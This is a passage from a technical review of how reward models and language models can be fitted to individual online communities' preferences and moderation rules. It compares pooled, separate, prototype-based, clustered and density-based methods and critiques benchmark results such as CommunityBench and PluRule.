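A separate model may be of little use outside its own community. Stanford warns about using an r/AskCulinary model on r/AskCarGuys, though the problem there may be unfamiliar subject matter. *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) examined a related task, training models to predict which posts would become controversial in one subreddit and then testing them on another. Models that used the text of early comments were more accurate overall, but they lost more accuracy on the new subreddit than models that used only how fast comments arrived and how the discussion branched. A reward model can't use these features, which transferred best, because it takes only text as input.

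Communities that discuss similar topics can have different tastes. Park and colleagues measured how people's writing changed when they commented in more than one of the subreddits in their study. People who moved from r/askscience to r/shittyaskscience became much less supportive and much more humorous. These shifts were nearly twenty times as large as those of people who posted in both r/republican and r/democrats. People who moved from r/wallstreetbets to r/stocks became more polite and formal, while those who moved to the spin-off r/wallstreetbetsnew changed little.

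This suggests that a developer could often group r/wallstreetbets with its spin-off but should separate r/askscience from its parody, at least for matters of style. A question about why the sky is blue could appear in either science forum, and a straight answer and a joke would probably form a contested pair. But how people write is only indirect evidence of how they vote. A direct test would be to train a predictor on one forum and use it to score the other's pairs.

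### How much data a separate model needs

A pooled model can be wrong about a community because other communities have different tastes. Statisticians call this error bias, and collecting more of the same data doesn't reduce it. A separate model avoids this bias but learns from fewer votes, so chance variation in those votes affects it more. The resulting error, called variance, shrinks as the community supplies more pairs.

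Suppose that a model has to learn a community's preferences on 50 equally common kinds of comparison, such as long against short answers or jokes against serious replies. For each kind, it estimates the probability p that the community prefers the first answer. With n training pairs, a separate model has n/50 labels of each kind, and its average squared error is

50 × p(1 − p) / n.

A pooled model with hundreds of thousands of pairs has almost no error from chance. But suppose the community's probabilities differ from the pool's by an amount b on m of the 50 kinds. The pooled model's average squared error is then mb²/50, so the separate model has the smaller error when

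n > 50² × p(1 − p) / (mb²).

The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in the estimated probabilities. The calculation uses p(1 − p) = 0.24, which corresponds to a 60/40 preference, and a community that differs from the pool by 10 points on ten of the 50 kinds.

| Pairs from the community | Separate model | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 10.0 points | 4.5 points |
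| 3,000 | 6.3 points | 4.5 points |
| 6,000 | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 30,000 | 2.0 points | 4.5 points |

The two models break even at 6,000 pairs. Thirteen of SHP's 18 subreddits have more training pairs than that, and the other five have fewer than 4,000 each. If the community differed by only 5 points on those ten kinds, the break-even point would rise to 24,000 pairs, which only six of the subreddits exceed. If it differed by 10 points on all 50 kinds, the break-even point would fall to 1,200. An unusual community therefore needs less data to justify its own model than a nearly typical one.

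Real models don't learn 50 preferences independently of one another, and the numbers would change with the model and the data. A separate model that starts from a trained one, as ValueScope's predictors did, needs fewer pairs because it already has reasonable estimates for most comparisons. Accuracy also penalizes a pooled model less than squared error does, because the model can misjudge the strength of a preference and still rank the pair correctly. *Cura* (2023), which describes a system that predicts whether particular Reddit users would upvote a post, suggests a practical minimum of 2,000 data points per community.

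### Pooled and separate models side by side

Goyal and colleagues trained several kinds of model to tell highly upvoted comments from ordinary ones, both on all 15 of *VASTU*'s subreddits together and on each one separately. The dataset has at most 5,000 comments from each subreddit. The scores are AUCs, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Type of model | Pooled | Separate (average) |
|---|---|---|
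| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT (language model) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT (language model) | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The separate models do better in every comparison, though each has only about a fifteenth of the training data. But the gain shrinks from 0.04 for logistic regression to 0.01 for the language models, which are the closest to a reward model. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a more capable model partly makes up for the lack of community-specific training. A language model can recognise a science forum from the way people write and apply different standards, which a logistic regression with one fixed weight per feature can't do. Language models also have more to learn from each subreddit's few thousand comments, so variance may be reducing the separate models' advantage.

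Even the 0.01 is uncertain, because Goyal and colleagues report a single AUC for each pooled model but an average over communities for the separate ones. These figures may not be comparable, for the same reason as the overall AUCs in *The Language of Approval*. Each *VASTU* subreddit contributes equal numbers of highly upvoted and ordinary comments, so different success rates can't distort the result, but a pooled model's AUC could still fall if it scores everything in one subreddit too high.

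Goyal and colleagues also tested DialogRPT without further training, and it reached only 0.59. They take this as a sign that Reddit-wide engagement patterns don't capture what particular communities approve of. But the pooled logistic regression also has no information about the community, and it reached 0.65, so at least part of DialogRPT's shortfall comes from its different training data and objective.

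*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports the opposite result. It predicts several kinds of judgement, including upvotes on stories, from a list of explicit criteria, and compares one model for a whole task with separate models for its subfields. The separate models were trained on a tenth of the data or less, and they did worse than the pooled model inside every subfield. Adding a subfield label raised the overall AUC for story upvotes, but only because some subfields have higher success rates than others. Within subfields, neither the label nor separate training helped on any task.

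The two results are compatible if the subfields differed less in taste than *VASTU*'s 15 subreddits, which range from r/AskHistorians to r/2007scape, a forum for players of an online game. The mixed results for individual subreddits in *The Language of Approval* also suggest deciding case by case whether to train a separate model.

Communities may differ more in what they remove than in what they upvote. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) compares models that predict moderators' decisions in 97 subreddits, scoring each subreddit separately before averaging. Models given information about the subreddit consistently did better than the same models without it. Comparing communities only by their votes could therefore miss much of what makes them distinctive.

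## Sharing most of a model and fitting the rest

A community with 3,000 labelled pairs may have too little data to train its own reward model, and its preferences may be too unusual for the pooled one. But much of what a reward model learns is useful in every community, such as how to tell a relevant answer from one that misses the question. A developer can therefore train most of the model on everyone's pairs and fit only a small part to each community. Putting the subreddit's name in the prompt also shares the weights, but it doesn't limit how communities can differ. Designs that do limit this need less data from each community.

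### PAL's prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, assume that everyone's preferences are blends of a few shared ones, which they call prototypes. In the more accurate of PAL's two versions, a network f turns an answer y into a list of numbers. Each prototype k has a network gₖ that turns the prompt x into a list of the same length, representing the kind of answer that the prototype favours. The inner product of the two lists, written ⟨f(y), gₖ(x)⟩, is high when they point in the same direction. User i's reward is

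rᵢ(x, y) = Σ wᵢₖ ⟨f(y), gₖ(x)⟩,

where the weights wᵢₖ are never negative and sum to 1 for each user. With two prototypes, a single number describes each user.

In PAL, i refers to an individual person, but it could also refer to a subreddit. Suppose the two prototypes match the invented communities A and B, where A scores answer 1 2.20 points above answer 2 and B scores it 1.39 points below. A third community that weights the prototypes equally would put answer 1 ahead by 0.40 points, which implies a 60% preference for it. Answer 2 would come first only if the third community's weight on A's prototype fell below 0.39.

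Training adjusts the networks and the weights together, using all the pairs for the networks and only a user's own pairs for that user's weights. When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the networks and fits only that user's weights, which takes few labels.

Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for the other design, in which each user has an ideal point and prefers answers close to it, with f simplified to a linear map. If there are enough users, the number of comparisons needed from each one grows with K, the number of prototypes, and not with D, the length of the lists that represent the answers. For a new user, though, part of the error bound shrinks only as the number of training users grows, and that number must be much larger than D². Even if D is only 100, this means well over 10,000 users. SHP has 18 subreddits and ComPRed has 187, so the guarantee is of little use for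 adding a new subreddit, although PAL might still work in practice.

The blending rule also limits which communities the model can fit. If every prototype scores a serious answer above a joke, so does every weighted average of them. A PAL model trained only on serious science forums could therefore never fit r/shittyaskscience, however many labels that forum supplied. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future versions keep learning new prototypes.

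### What PAL's percentages compare

PAL's main text experiment uses simulated preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Paid annotators had originally compared the summaries in pairs. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) kept the annotators' identities but replaced their judgements, so that seven of the ten busiest annotators always preferred the longer summary and the other three always preferred the shorter one. PAL uses these labels and adds 31 new users with preferences assigned in the same way.

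| Model | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, one setting per user | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL, one prototype | 60.0% | – |
| PAL, two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

P-DPO, a method from Li, Zhou and colleagues, adds a learned list of numbers for each user to the language model's input. The PAL abstract reports gains of 1.7% for known users and 36% for new ones "compared to the previous best method", which is P-DPO. These gains are in percentage points, so the 36% gain is a rise from about 55% to 92%.

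PAL's gain over P-DPO for new users comes mostly from having ten labelled pairs from each of them. P-DPO had none and fell back on a generic setting intended to behave like ordinary DPO. Ten labels are also plenty for this task, because a single one shows whether a user prefers long or short summaries. A program that counted words and looked at one label per user would get every later pair right, apart from ties.

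The simulation is also the worst possible case for a pooled model, because the two groups disagree on every pair. PAL improves from 60.0% to 92.8% with a second prototype, which shows that the method can separate two opposed groups. Real communities agree on most pairs, so the gain there would be much smaller.

PAL's ideal-point version got 90.0% for known users but only 73.4% for new ones, and raising the number of labels from 10 to 100 added just one point. Fitting a few weights therefore does not guarantee that a model adapts well.

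Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on unaltered human choices between AI-generated images, where it scored 70.5% against 68.0% for the leading model. But they used only one prototype, which makes PAL a pooled model, because they thought strict labelling instructions had left the annotators little room to disagree. The result therefore supports PAL's architecture but doesn't show that fitting different groups separately helps.

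The gain is far smaller with the annotators' real judgements of the Reddit summaries. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) divided 21 annotators into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. The pooled model got 52.1% of pairs right, and the two cluster models got 53.2% and 52.7%. All three results are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the models had learned little about anyone's preferences, and this preliminary study can't show how much the annotators differed.

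Li, Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence from real people, using PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. One version of P-DPO represents each user as a blend of 100 shared clusters, much as PAL does. It won 65.8% of 76 comparisons against ordinary DPO, even though both models received the users' written descriptions of themselves. However, GPT-4o judged the comparisons by playing the part of each user, and ties counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good models could each score above 50%.

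### Grouping people by their judgements

PAL treats each user as a blend of preference types, whereas clustering assigns each user to one group and trains a reward model for each group. Clustering groups people by their judgments, so two people from the same country or forum can be placed in different groups.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a clustering method called PREC in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, also listed at an ICML 2026 workshop as *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*. PREC first trains a shared network on everyone's data without the preference labels. It then assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their labels, retrains each reward model mainly on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps. Retraining also gives everyone else's labels a small weight, so that a small group's model doesn't overfit.

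The obvious alternative is to fit a model to each person first and then group similar models. If each person supplies only a few labels, those models are unreliable, and so are the groups. Kim and colleagues compared the approaches on 30 simulated users, who each labelled 50 clips of a simulated robot's movement as good or bad. They scored the groups from −1 to 1, with higher scores when members' true preferences were similar within each group and different between groups. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative 0.62, but with five groups the scores were 0.54 and 0.27.

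The researchers then trained a policy for each group. Three or five policies generally gave users more of what they wanted than one shared policy or 30 individual ones, including among the worst-off 30% of users. This was still true when the researchers altered 28% of the labels. They expect individual models to do as well when each person supplies plenty of data. Because the users were formulas with three adjustable weights, the experiment tests the clustering procedure, not whether human tastes fall into groups.

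Reddit doesn't publish who cast each vote, so a developer can't use its vote totals to cluster voters but could cluster subreddits instead, treating each one as a user. In the earlier calculation with 50 kinds of comparison, a separate model trained on 3,000 pairs had a typical error of 6.3 points, against 4.5 for the pooled model. If four subreddits of that size had the same tastes, a shared model trained on their 12,000 pairs would have a typical error of 3.2 points. The developer could misjudge which subreddits are alike, though, because that judgment relies on the same scarce votes.

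Other methods look for groups without knowing who supplied which label. *MiCRo* (2025) learns a mixture of reward models from ordinary preference pairs. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) learns a distribution of reward functions from annotators' disagreements. Given the limits of anonymous labels, these methods may capture how much people disagree without identifying the groups.

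### Learning how one group differs from a global model

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SCPO, that starts with a reward model trained on broad preference data and fine-tunes a copy for one country. To focus the fine-tuning on what is distinctive about that country, SCPO changes the training data in two ways.

The first change, filtering, drops most pairs on which the global model already agrees with the label. The second reduces the weight of pairs on which the global model strongly disagrees with the label. If the global model scores the rejected answer g points above the preferred one, the pair's weight is e^(−g/β), where β is a setting close to 1. With β at 1, a half-point gap gives a weight of 0.61, and a three-point gap gives 0.05. Oh and colleagues reason that a large disagreement is more likely to reflect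 a mistake or an extreme view, while a small one may reflect a real cultural difference.

Filtering or weighting alone distorts what the new model learns. Suppose that 90% of a country's labels favour answer 1 and the global model agrees. Filtering discards those labels and keeps the 10% that favour answer 2, so the new model learns that the country prefers answer 2. Weighting pulls the new model too far toward the global model. With β at 1, the loss on a pair is lowest when the new model's score gap equals the country's own gap plus the global model's gap. If the global model had learned community A's preferences and a developer fine-tuned it for B, the new model would favour answer 1 on their contested pair by 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81 points, even though B rejects answer 1 80% of the time.

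Oh and colleagues tested SCPO on PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They used two global models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the newer, larger Tülu 3. The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries. The last column covers only the pairs on which the OpenAssistant model disagrees with the country's label, so that model scores zero there by definition.

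| Method | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 | OpenAssistant, disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 58.6% | 62.6% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 62.9% | 27.4% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 39.1% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% | 18.2% |
| Both | 62.7% | 61.4% | 40.6% |
| Both, tuned | 63.4% | 61.8% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone makes both models less accurate than guessing overall, as one would expect if they had learned to contradict the global model. Weighting alone gives the lowest accuracy of any fine-tuned model on the disputed pairs. The effects partly cancel when the two changes are combined, and the tuned combination beats ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 points on the OpenAssistant model. A control supports the choice of pairs. With weighting and training sets of the same size, SCPO's filter gave 63.7% and a random selection gave 60.3%.

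On Tülu 3, ordinary fine-tuning beats the global model by only 0.3 points, and the best version of SCPO beats ordinary fine-tuning by less than 0.2. Either the stronger model already captured most of what these participants wanted, or there was too little data to teach it more.

The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points comes from Mexico alone, and results for single countries are shaky because the test sets are small. Oh and colleagues included countries with more than 20 participants and put about 15% of each country's participants in the test set, so a country's test set could have only three or four people. They report that SCPO's scores matched national survey answers better than the global model's did, with similarity of 89.7 against 83.0 on a 100-point scale. But they ran this comparison only for four countries where SCPO had already done best on PRISM, and Australia's score fell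 slightly.

They warn that national averages can hide minorities within a country. All the PRISM conversations they used were in English, including those from Chile and Mexico, so the participants may not have been typical of their countries.

### Is a subreddit the right unit?

Subreddits have the same problem, since one forum can contain opposing camps and two forums can share most of their members. Ghaffari and colleagues drew on 301,429 users and 16 million comments from 112 subreddits about urban well-being. Of their five ways of grouping users, grouping by subreddit produced the most recognisable but least realistic replies. The table compares all five, using the ten largest groups under each.

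| Users grouped by | Overlap with subreddits | Ease of identification | Similarity to real comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subreddit | – | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| Shared subreddit activity | 0.586 | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| Activity and writing combined | 0.522 | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| Who replies to whom | 0.327 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| What they write | 0.319 | 0.132 | 0.205 |

The overlap column reports normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. Ease of identification is the F1 score of a classifier that predicts which group a generated reply was meant for. Guessing would score about 0.1. The last column reports MAUVE.

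The replies become steadily less recognisable and more realistic as the groupings move away from subreddit boundaries. Neither column shows which grouping is best for a reward model. Subreddits have topics, so a classifier can recognise a reply by its topic, such as cycling, without detecting any difference in taste. The test prompts also came from different groups under each method, which makes the scores harder to compare.

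A single model trained on all the data without group names scored 0.239 on MAUVE, higher than any of the five. This may not be evidence for pooling, because Ghaffari and colleagues calculated the score from 200 samples instead of 2,000, and MAUVE is sensitive to sample size.

The direct test would be to train reward models under each grouping and see which models best predict the same held-out votes. Subreddits are the more practical grouping because votes are already sorted by subreddit, while a group of like-minded users scattered across 50 forums has no vote totals of its own. A developer also usually knows which forum an answer is for. It therefore makes sense to start with subreddits and merge those whose votes agree.

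### Communities without labelled pairs

A support forum may have years of replies but no votes to turn into preference pairs. Gerard and Volkova propose density-guided response optimisation (DGRO) for such communities. DGRO treats an answer as preferred if it resembles what the community has already accepted in similar contexts.

An existing language model first converts every past post and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings are close together. For a new post, DGRO finds the 150 most similar past posts and collects the replies to them. It then scores a candidate answer x by its local density,

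density(x) = average of exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where the xⱼ are the embeddings of those replies and σ sets how quickly the influence of a reply fades with distance. A nearby reply adds almost 1 to the average and a distant one almost 0. Of two candidates, DGRO labels the denser one as preferred, and the developer can train a policy on these artificial pairs with DPO.

Gerard and Volkova checked the density scores against SHP's real labels. They also tested a global version, which compares each answer with 1,000 random replies from the subreddit regardless of topic. The supervised model is the larger version of SteamSHP, trained on labelled pairs.

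| Subreddit | Local density | Global density | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHR | 71% | 68% | 75% |
| r/AskBaking | 60% | 53% | 65% |
| r/AskCulinary | 57% | 51% | 72% |
| r/AskHistorians | 72% | 60% | 74% |
| r/ChangeMyView | 61% | 57% | 68% |
| r/AskSocialScience | 64% | 59% | 80% |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 65% | 49% | 72% |

(The paper's text and tables disagree in places, and the figures here come from the tables. The text gives a range of 58–72% for local density, describes global density as near chance despite the 68% on r/AskHR, and lists five subreddits, two of which are missing from the table of results.)

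Local density beats global density in all seven subreddits, by an average of about 8 points, so what counts as a typical answer depends on the question. Local density trails the supervised model by 8 points on average, but the gap ranges from 2 points on r/AskHistorians to 16 on r/AskSocialScience. Both subreddits have fewer than 200 test pairs. The paper gives a margin of error of 1 point for local density on r/AskSocialScience, but the usual formula gives about 7.

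That the method works at all on SHP is a little surprising, because the past replies include losing comments as well as winners. Density therefore measures how typical an answer is, and voters apparently tend to favour typical answers. Gerard and Volkova argue that the scores reflect real community judgement and not a fixed bias, since accuracy rises when voters agree more strongly. But a simple bias could produce the same pattern. If density and voters both favoured longer replies, for example, accuracy would also be highest where voters agreed most strongly.

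The method needs little data. It reached 95% of its best accuracy with 50 to 250 training pairs in five of the subreddits, and with 1,450 on r/AskHistorians. That threshold is easier to reach where the best accuracy is low. On r/AskCulinary the best was 57%, so the threshold was only 54%.

Gerard and Volkova then applied DGRO to eating-disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and to Russian-language discussions of a conflict on the social network VK. Language models acting as judges preferred its replies to those of an untuned model 72–81% of the time. Against a model trained simply to imitate the community's posts, it won only 54–58%, so imitation accounts for much of the improvement. (The text gives 58.8% for one of the latter comparisons where the table has 53.8%.)

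### Acceptance is not endorsement

A reply can remain on a forum because members liked it, because nobody read it, or because the moderators missed it. People who objected may have kept quiet or left. Gerard and Volkova therefore treat acceptance as a description of what happens in a community, shaped by its most active members and its moderators, and not as evidence of what all its members want.

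The difference matters most where a community's habits are harmful. If an eating-disorder forum's archive contained many replies encouraging people to skip meals, DGRO would score another such reply highly and have no way to correct the error. Voting at least lets members reject a common kind of answer, whereas density rewards an answer for being common. An organised group could exploit this by flooding a forum with similar posts. Density also penalises a reply that corrects a widespread mistake, because few earlier replies resemble it.

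Gerard and Volkova advise against using DGRO across a whole platform. They recommend it only for stable communities with established norms and enough past replies to estimate density, and only if the community consents and members have a way to object. They still consider explicit human judgements necessary for communities that are small, polarised or changing quickly, though labels are often hardest to collect there.

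## How general-purpose models do across communities

The methods described so far all need data from the community, such as votes, labels or an archive of old replies. A developer without such data can still describe the community to a broadly trained model. The model may then pick the wrong answer because it lacks information about the community's preferences, which a fuller description can fix. If it has that information and still picks the wrong answer, the developer needs a better model.

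### Whose opinions reward models favour

A reward model may fit some groups better than others even if it was trained on none of their judgements. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured this for seven open reward models, mostly in the third quarter of 2024. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 questions from Pew surveys. Elle converted each question's scores into shares that add up to 100% and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. An alignment of 1 means the model's shares match the group's exactly, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible.

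The level of alignment depended mostly on the model. In a second test, on the PRISM data, alignment with participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the ranking of groups by alignment was broadly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. People from the American South and people with less formal education ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

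These rankings may not show which groups' views the models favour. If a model gives both answers to a yes-or-no question equal scores, a group that answers yes 55% of the time gets an alignment of 0.95 and a group that answers yes 90% of the time gets 0.60, although the model favours neither answer. Any model with fairly flat scores would therefore seem to represent groups whose members mostly agree with each other badly, which could explain some of the agreement between models.

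Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a demographic attribute to the prompt, as a one-line biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the attribute with its answer filled in. All three had very small effects, and most models matched the target group better without them. This is unsurprising for reward models trained on pairs without such descriptions. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that adding subreddit names did not help models trained without them.

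### Picking a community's favourite answer

Chatbots are trained far more on using background information in a prompt, so they are a fairer test of whether a description of a community is enough. Lin and Wei built CommunityBench from 6,919 subreddits. Its 12,149 items date from December 2020 to September 2025. For each subreddit, GPT-4o wrote a profile summarising the 50 most upvoted posts and the style of the discussions. In the main task, a model receives the profile, a post and about four comments, and must pick the comment that the community scored highest.

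In the other three tasks, the model predicts how the community's support divides among the comments, works out which community a set of preferences came from, or writes a reply in the community's style. The table shows five of the 17 models, the newest of which date from mid-2025.

| Model | Favourite answer | Rank agreement | Distance from vote shares | Community identified | Style rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
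| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 0.15 | 0.136 | 82.3% | 206 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.14 | 0.131 | 84.3% | 256 |
| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 0.17 | 0.114 | 82.2% | 479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 0.01 | 0.113 | 29.2% | 812 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 0.04 | 0.246 | 47.4% | −166 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored highest on the main task, at 40.3%, where guessing would get about 25%. Rank agreement is measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the predicted order of the comments matches the true order and 0 if the two are unrelated. The best model on this measure, Grok-4, reached only 0.17.

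A model can do well in the distance column without predicting which comments a community likes. If it gives each of four comments 25%, it is never very far from the truth, but it hasn't ranked them. DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest distance of all 17 models but almost no rank agreement. R1 may also have run out of tokens before answering, because it reasons at length first and Lin and Wei capped every output at 1,024 tokens.

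R1 nevertheless got the highest style rating. Three language models judged how well the replies matched the profile, so the rating measures how well a model imitates a description, not what the community would upvote.

GPT-4o could usually identify the community, but seldom the answer that community preferred. When Lin and Wei removed the votes, it kept 92% of its accuracy at identifying communities, presumably because the topics and wording were enough. The subreddit classifier in ComPO could also recognise a forum without capturing its preferences.

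Accuracy rose for every model tested when the profile replaced the subreddit's basic information, and rose again when raw conversations replaced the profile. Part of the problem is therefore that the models don't know enough about the communities.

### How CommunityBench estimates vote shares

Reddit publishes a comment's net score s, which is upvotes U minus downvotes D, but not U and D themselves. It does publish the share of upvotes, r, for the post above the comment. Lin and Wei use s and r to infer the comment's votes without spelling out the step. The simplest way is to assume that the comment has the same upvote share as its post, which gives

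U = rs / (2r − 1).

If 90% of the votes on a post are upvotes, a comment with a score of 40 would have 45 upvotes and 5 downvotes, and a comment with a score of 10 would have 11.25 upvotes and 1.25 downvotes. The method then adds rk₀ imaginary upvotes to each comment, where r is the post's share of upvotes and k₀ is a constant, so that a few votes don't produce extreme results. With k₀ set to 10, each comment gains 9 upvotes, which brings the totals to 54 and 20.25. Dividing each total by their sum gives the first comment 73% of the community's support and the second 27%.

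On this reading, the estimate can't show which comment divided the community, because every comment under a post gets the same upvote share. The shares also depend on how many people saw each comment. CommunityBench has no timing rule like SHP's, so an early comment may be the "favourite" because of its head start. The best possible score on the main task could be well below 100%.

### Why small communities score lower

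Lin and Wei plotted accuracy against subscriber numbers and found that models did clearly worse in small communities. They see this as a sign that alignment depends on how much data a community has produced. Training data from the public internet probably includes far more text from r/AskHistorians than from a forum with 2,000 members.

But small forums also get fewer votes, so their rankings depend more on chance. Even a model that perfectly captured a small community's preferences would therefore get more items wrong there. Comparing large and small communities on items with similar vote totals would help separate the two explanations.

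SteamSHP seemed to show the opposite, scoring highest in the subreddits that supplied the fewest pairs. But those subreddits all had at least 100,000 subscribers, so their scores are weak evidence about very small communities.

### Getting the average right and the occasion wrong

A model's output can be broadly accurate about a community and still wrong about how it will react to a particular event. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview write comments on 2020 news stories about COVID-19, first without naming the subreddit in the prompt and then naming it. They compared the generated comments with 9,947 real ones from 207 subreddits.

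Naming the subreddit helped the models reproduce broad differences, such as which communities were more negative overall, but helped much less with individual stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the community's attitude (positive, negative or neutral) 63% of the time without the name and 62% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview improved from 59% to 63%.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the gains largely collapse at the level of single events. This is too harsh for attitude, because even the community's own top comment matched on attitude only 68% of the time. Their results for tone support the conclusion better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was sarcastic in 37% of its comments, compared with 22% of real ones. When it was given the subreddit's description and told to reason step by step, its rate of sarcasm fell to 22%, matching the real rate, but its exact matches with the community's tone also fell, from 36%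 to 31%.

The name also hurt about as many communities as it helped. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, tone matches improved in 79 subreddits and got worse in 85. With the newer model, they improved in 95 and got worse in 75. Each subreddit had only about 11 posts, so many of these changes could be due to chance.

### Applying rules the model can read

A community's rules make a clearer test than its tastes because they are written down. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collects 13,371 comments from 1,989 subreddits, each with a public moderator reply saying it broke a particular rule. It pairs each one with a comment from the same discussion that drew no such reply. A model reads the community's full list of rules and one of the comments, then chooses the broken rule or "no rules broken". Three of the researchers checked 100 of the labels by hand and found 96 correct.

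GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, got 57.7% right. Always answering "no rules broken" would get 50%, so the researchers describe GPT-5.2 as only slightly better than a trivial baseline. That understates its performance a little, because the baseline never catches a violation. GPT-5.2 identified the exact rule for 43% of violating comments, from a list of typically about eight.

The larger practical problem is false alarms, because GPT-5.2 cleared only 72% of the comments that had broken no rule. In a forum where 20 of every 1,000 comments break a rule, a model with those rates would correctly flag about 9 comments and wrongly flag more than 270. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because the benchmark favours unpopular comments as its examples of comments that break no rule. Reddit is already introducing a tool of this kind, called Rules Hub. According to Android Authority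 (2026), it uses language models to judge whether a post or comment matches the intent of a subreddit's rule, and moderators choose whether it flags suspected violations or removes them automatically.

GPT-5.2 did best on rules about civility (69%) and scored below the 50% baseline on rules about relevance (44%) and low effort (43%). Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models handle universal rules better than local ones. Their own check supports this only weakly, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.40 between how widespread a type of rule was and how accurately models applied it.

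Some of the errors are also debatable. In one comment on r/santamonica, a user accused another of working for a hotel's owner and then insulted the owner. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting others, while the moderator had cited a rule against calling people paid shills. The comment arguably broke both. The benchmark also matches comments from 2005 to 2023 with the rules in force in November 2025, so a few moderators may have been applying a different rule.

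### Past decisions fill in what the rules leave out

*Decoding the Rule Book* found that subreddits enforce seemingly identical rules differently, using unwritten criteria. Past decisions are one way to convey those criteria. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested whether they help on PluRule, using Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of text. Jev received the rules alone, and then the rules with up to five similar past decisions from the same subreddit.

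| Jev's information | Exact rule found | Compliant comments cleared | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set, rules only | 35.3% | 61.4% | 48.4% |
| Full test set, rules and decisions | 43.9% | 63.2% | 53.6% |
| Six largest communities, rules only | 37.1% | 68.3% | 52.7% |
| Six largest communities, rules and decisions | 62.3% | 67.8% | 65.1% |

In the six largest communities, Jev identified 62% of violations when given past decisions, up from 37% without them, and did not raise noticeably more false alarms. The gain on the full test set was smaller, at 5.2 points, but about 40% of the test pairs come from subreddits with no earlier decisions to retrieve. If the gain there was zero, the gain on the remaining pairs was nearly 9 points.

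The experiment can't show whether Jev learned how each community interprets its rules or just which rules its moderators cite most often. Access to past decisions also isn't enough to improve every model consistently. Laya, a second model of the same type, gained 1.4 points on the full test set but lost 1.4 in the six largest communities.

Communities may also share criteria but weigh them differently. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* predicted moderation outcomes from explicit criteria. For long-form posts, a model with one set of weights for all the subreddits had an AUC of 0.61, while models with the same criteria but separate weights for each subreddit scored 0.09 to 0.23 higher. The paper concludes that some of what looks like unspoken taste in pooled data is really disagreement about which stated criteria matter. (The pooled figure includes comparisons across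 subreddits, so the gap isn't purely a difference in weights.)

Training can also improve how well models apply community rules. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models to pick the broken rule from a community's full list, using data from Reddit and the similar platform Lemmy. The models worked well even on communities and rules absent from the training data. A general model's poor score on PluRule therefore doesn't mean every community needs its own model.

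### When the prompt states the preference

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can follow a preference that is part of the request. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 questions, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail. Language models then wrote a new prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt was for a precise legal definition and another was for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model should prefer a different answer for each prompt.

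The best of 24 reward models, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly. It put the right answer first among all four 49.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen3-235B, a far larger language model prompted to rank the answers, did about equally well (69.8% and 49.3%). But when Zhou and Li reworded each request twice, Skywork gave the same ranking for all three versions in 58% of cases, and Qwen did so in only 16%.

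On RMGAP, reward models that picked the right answer from four about 40% of the time ranked about 63% of pairs correctly. If CommunityBench works similarly, its best score, also about 40%, is roughly equivalent to a pairwise accuracy of 63%. That is close to the 65% that Kumar and colleagues' models reached after training on Reddit votes, so the CommunityBench score is better than it sounds.

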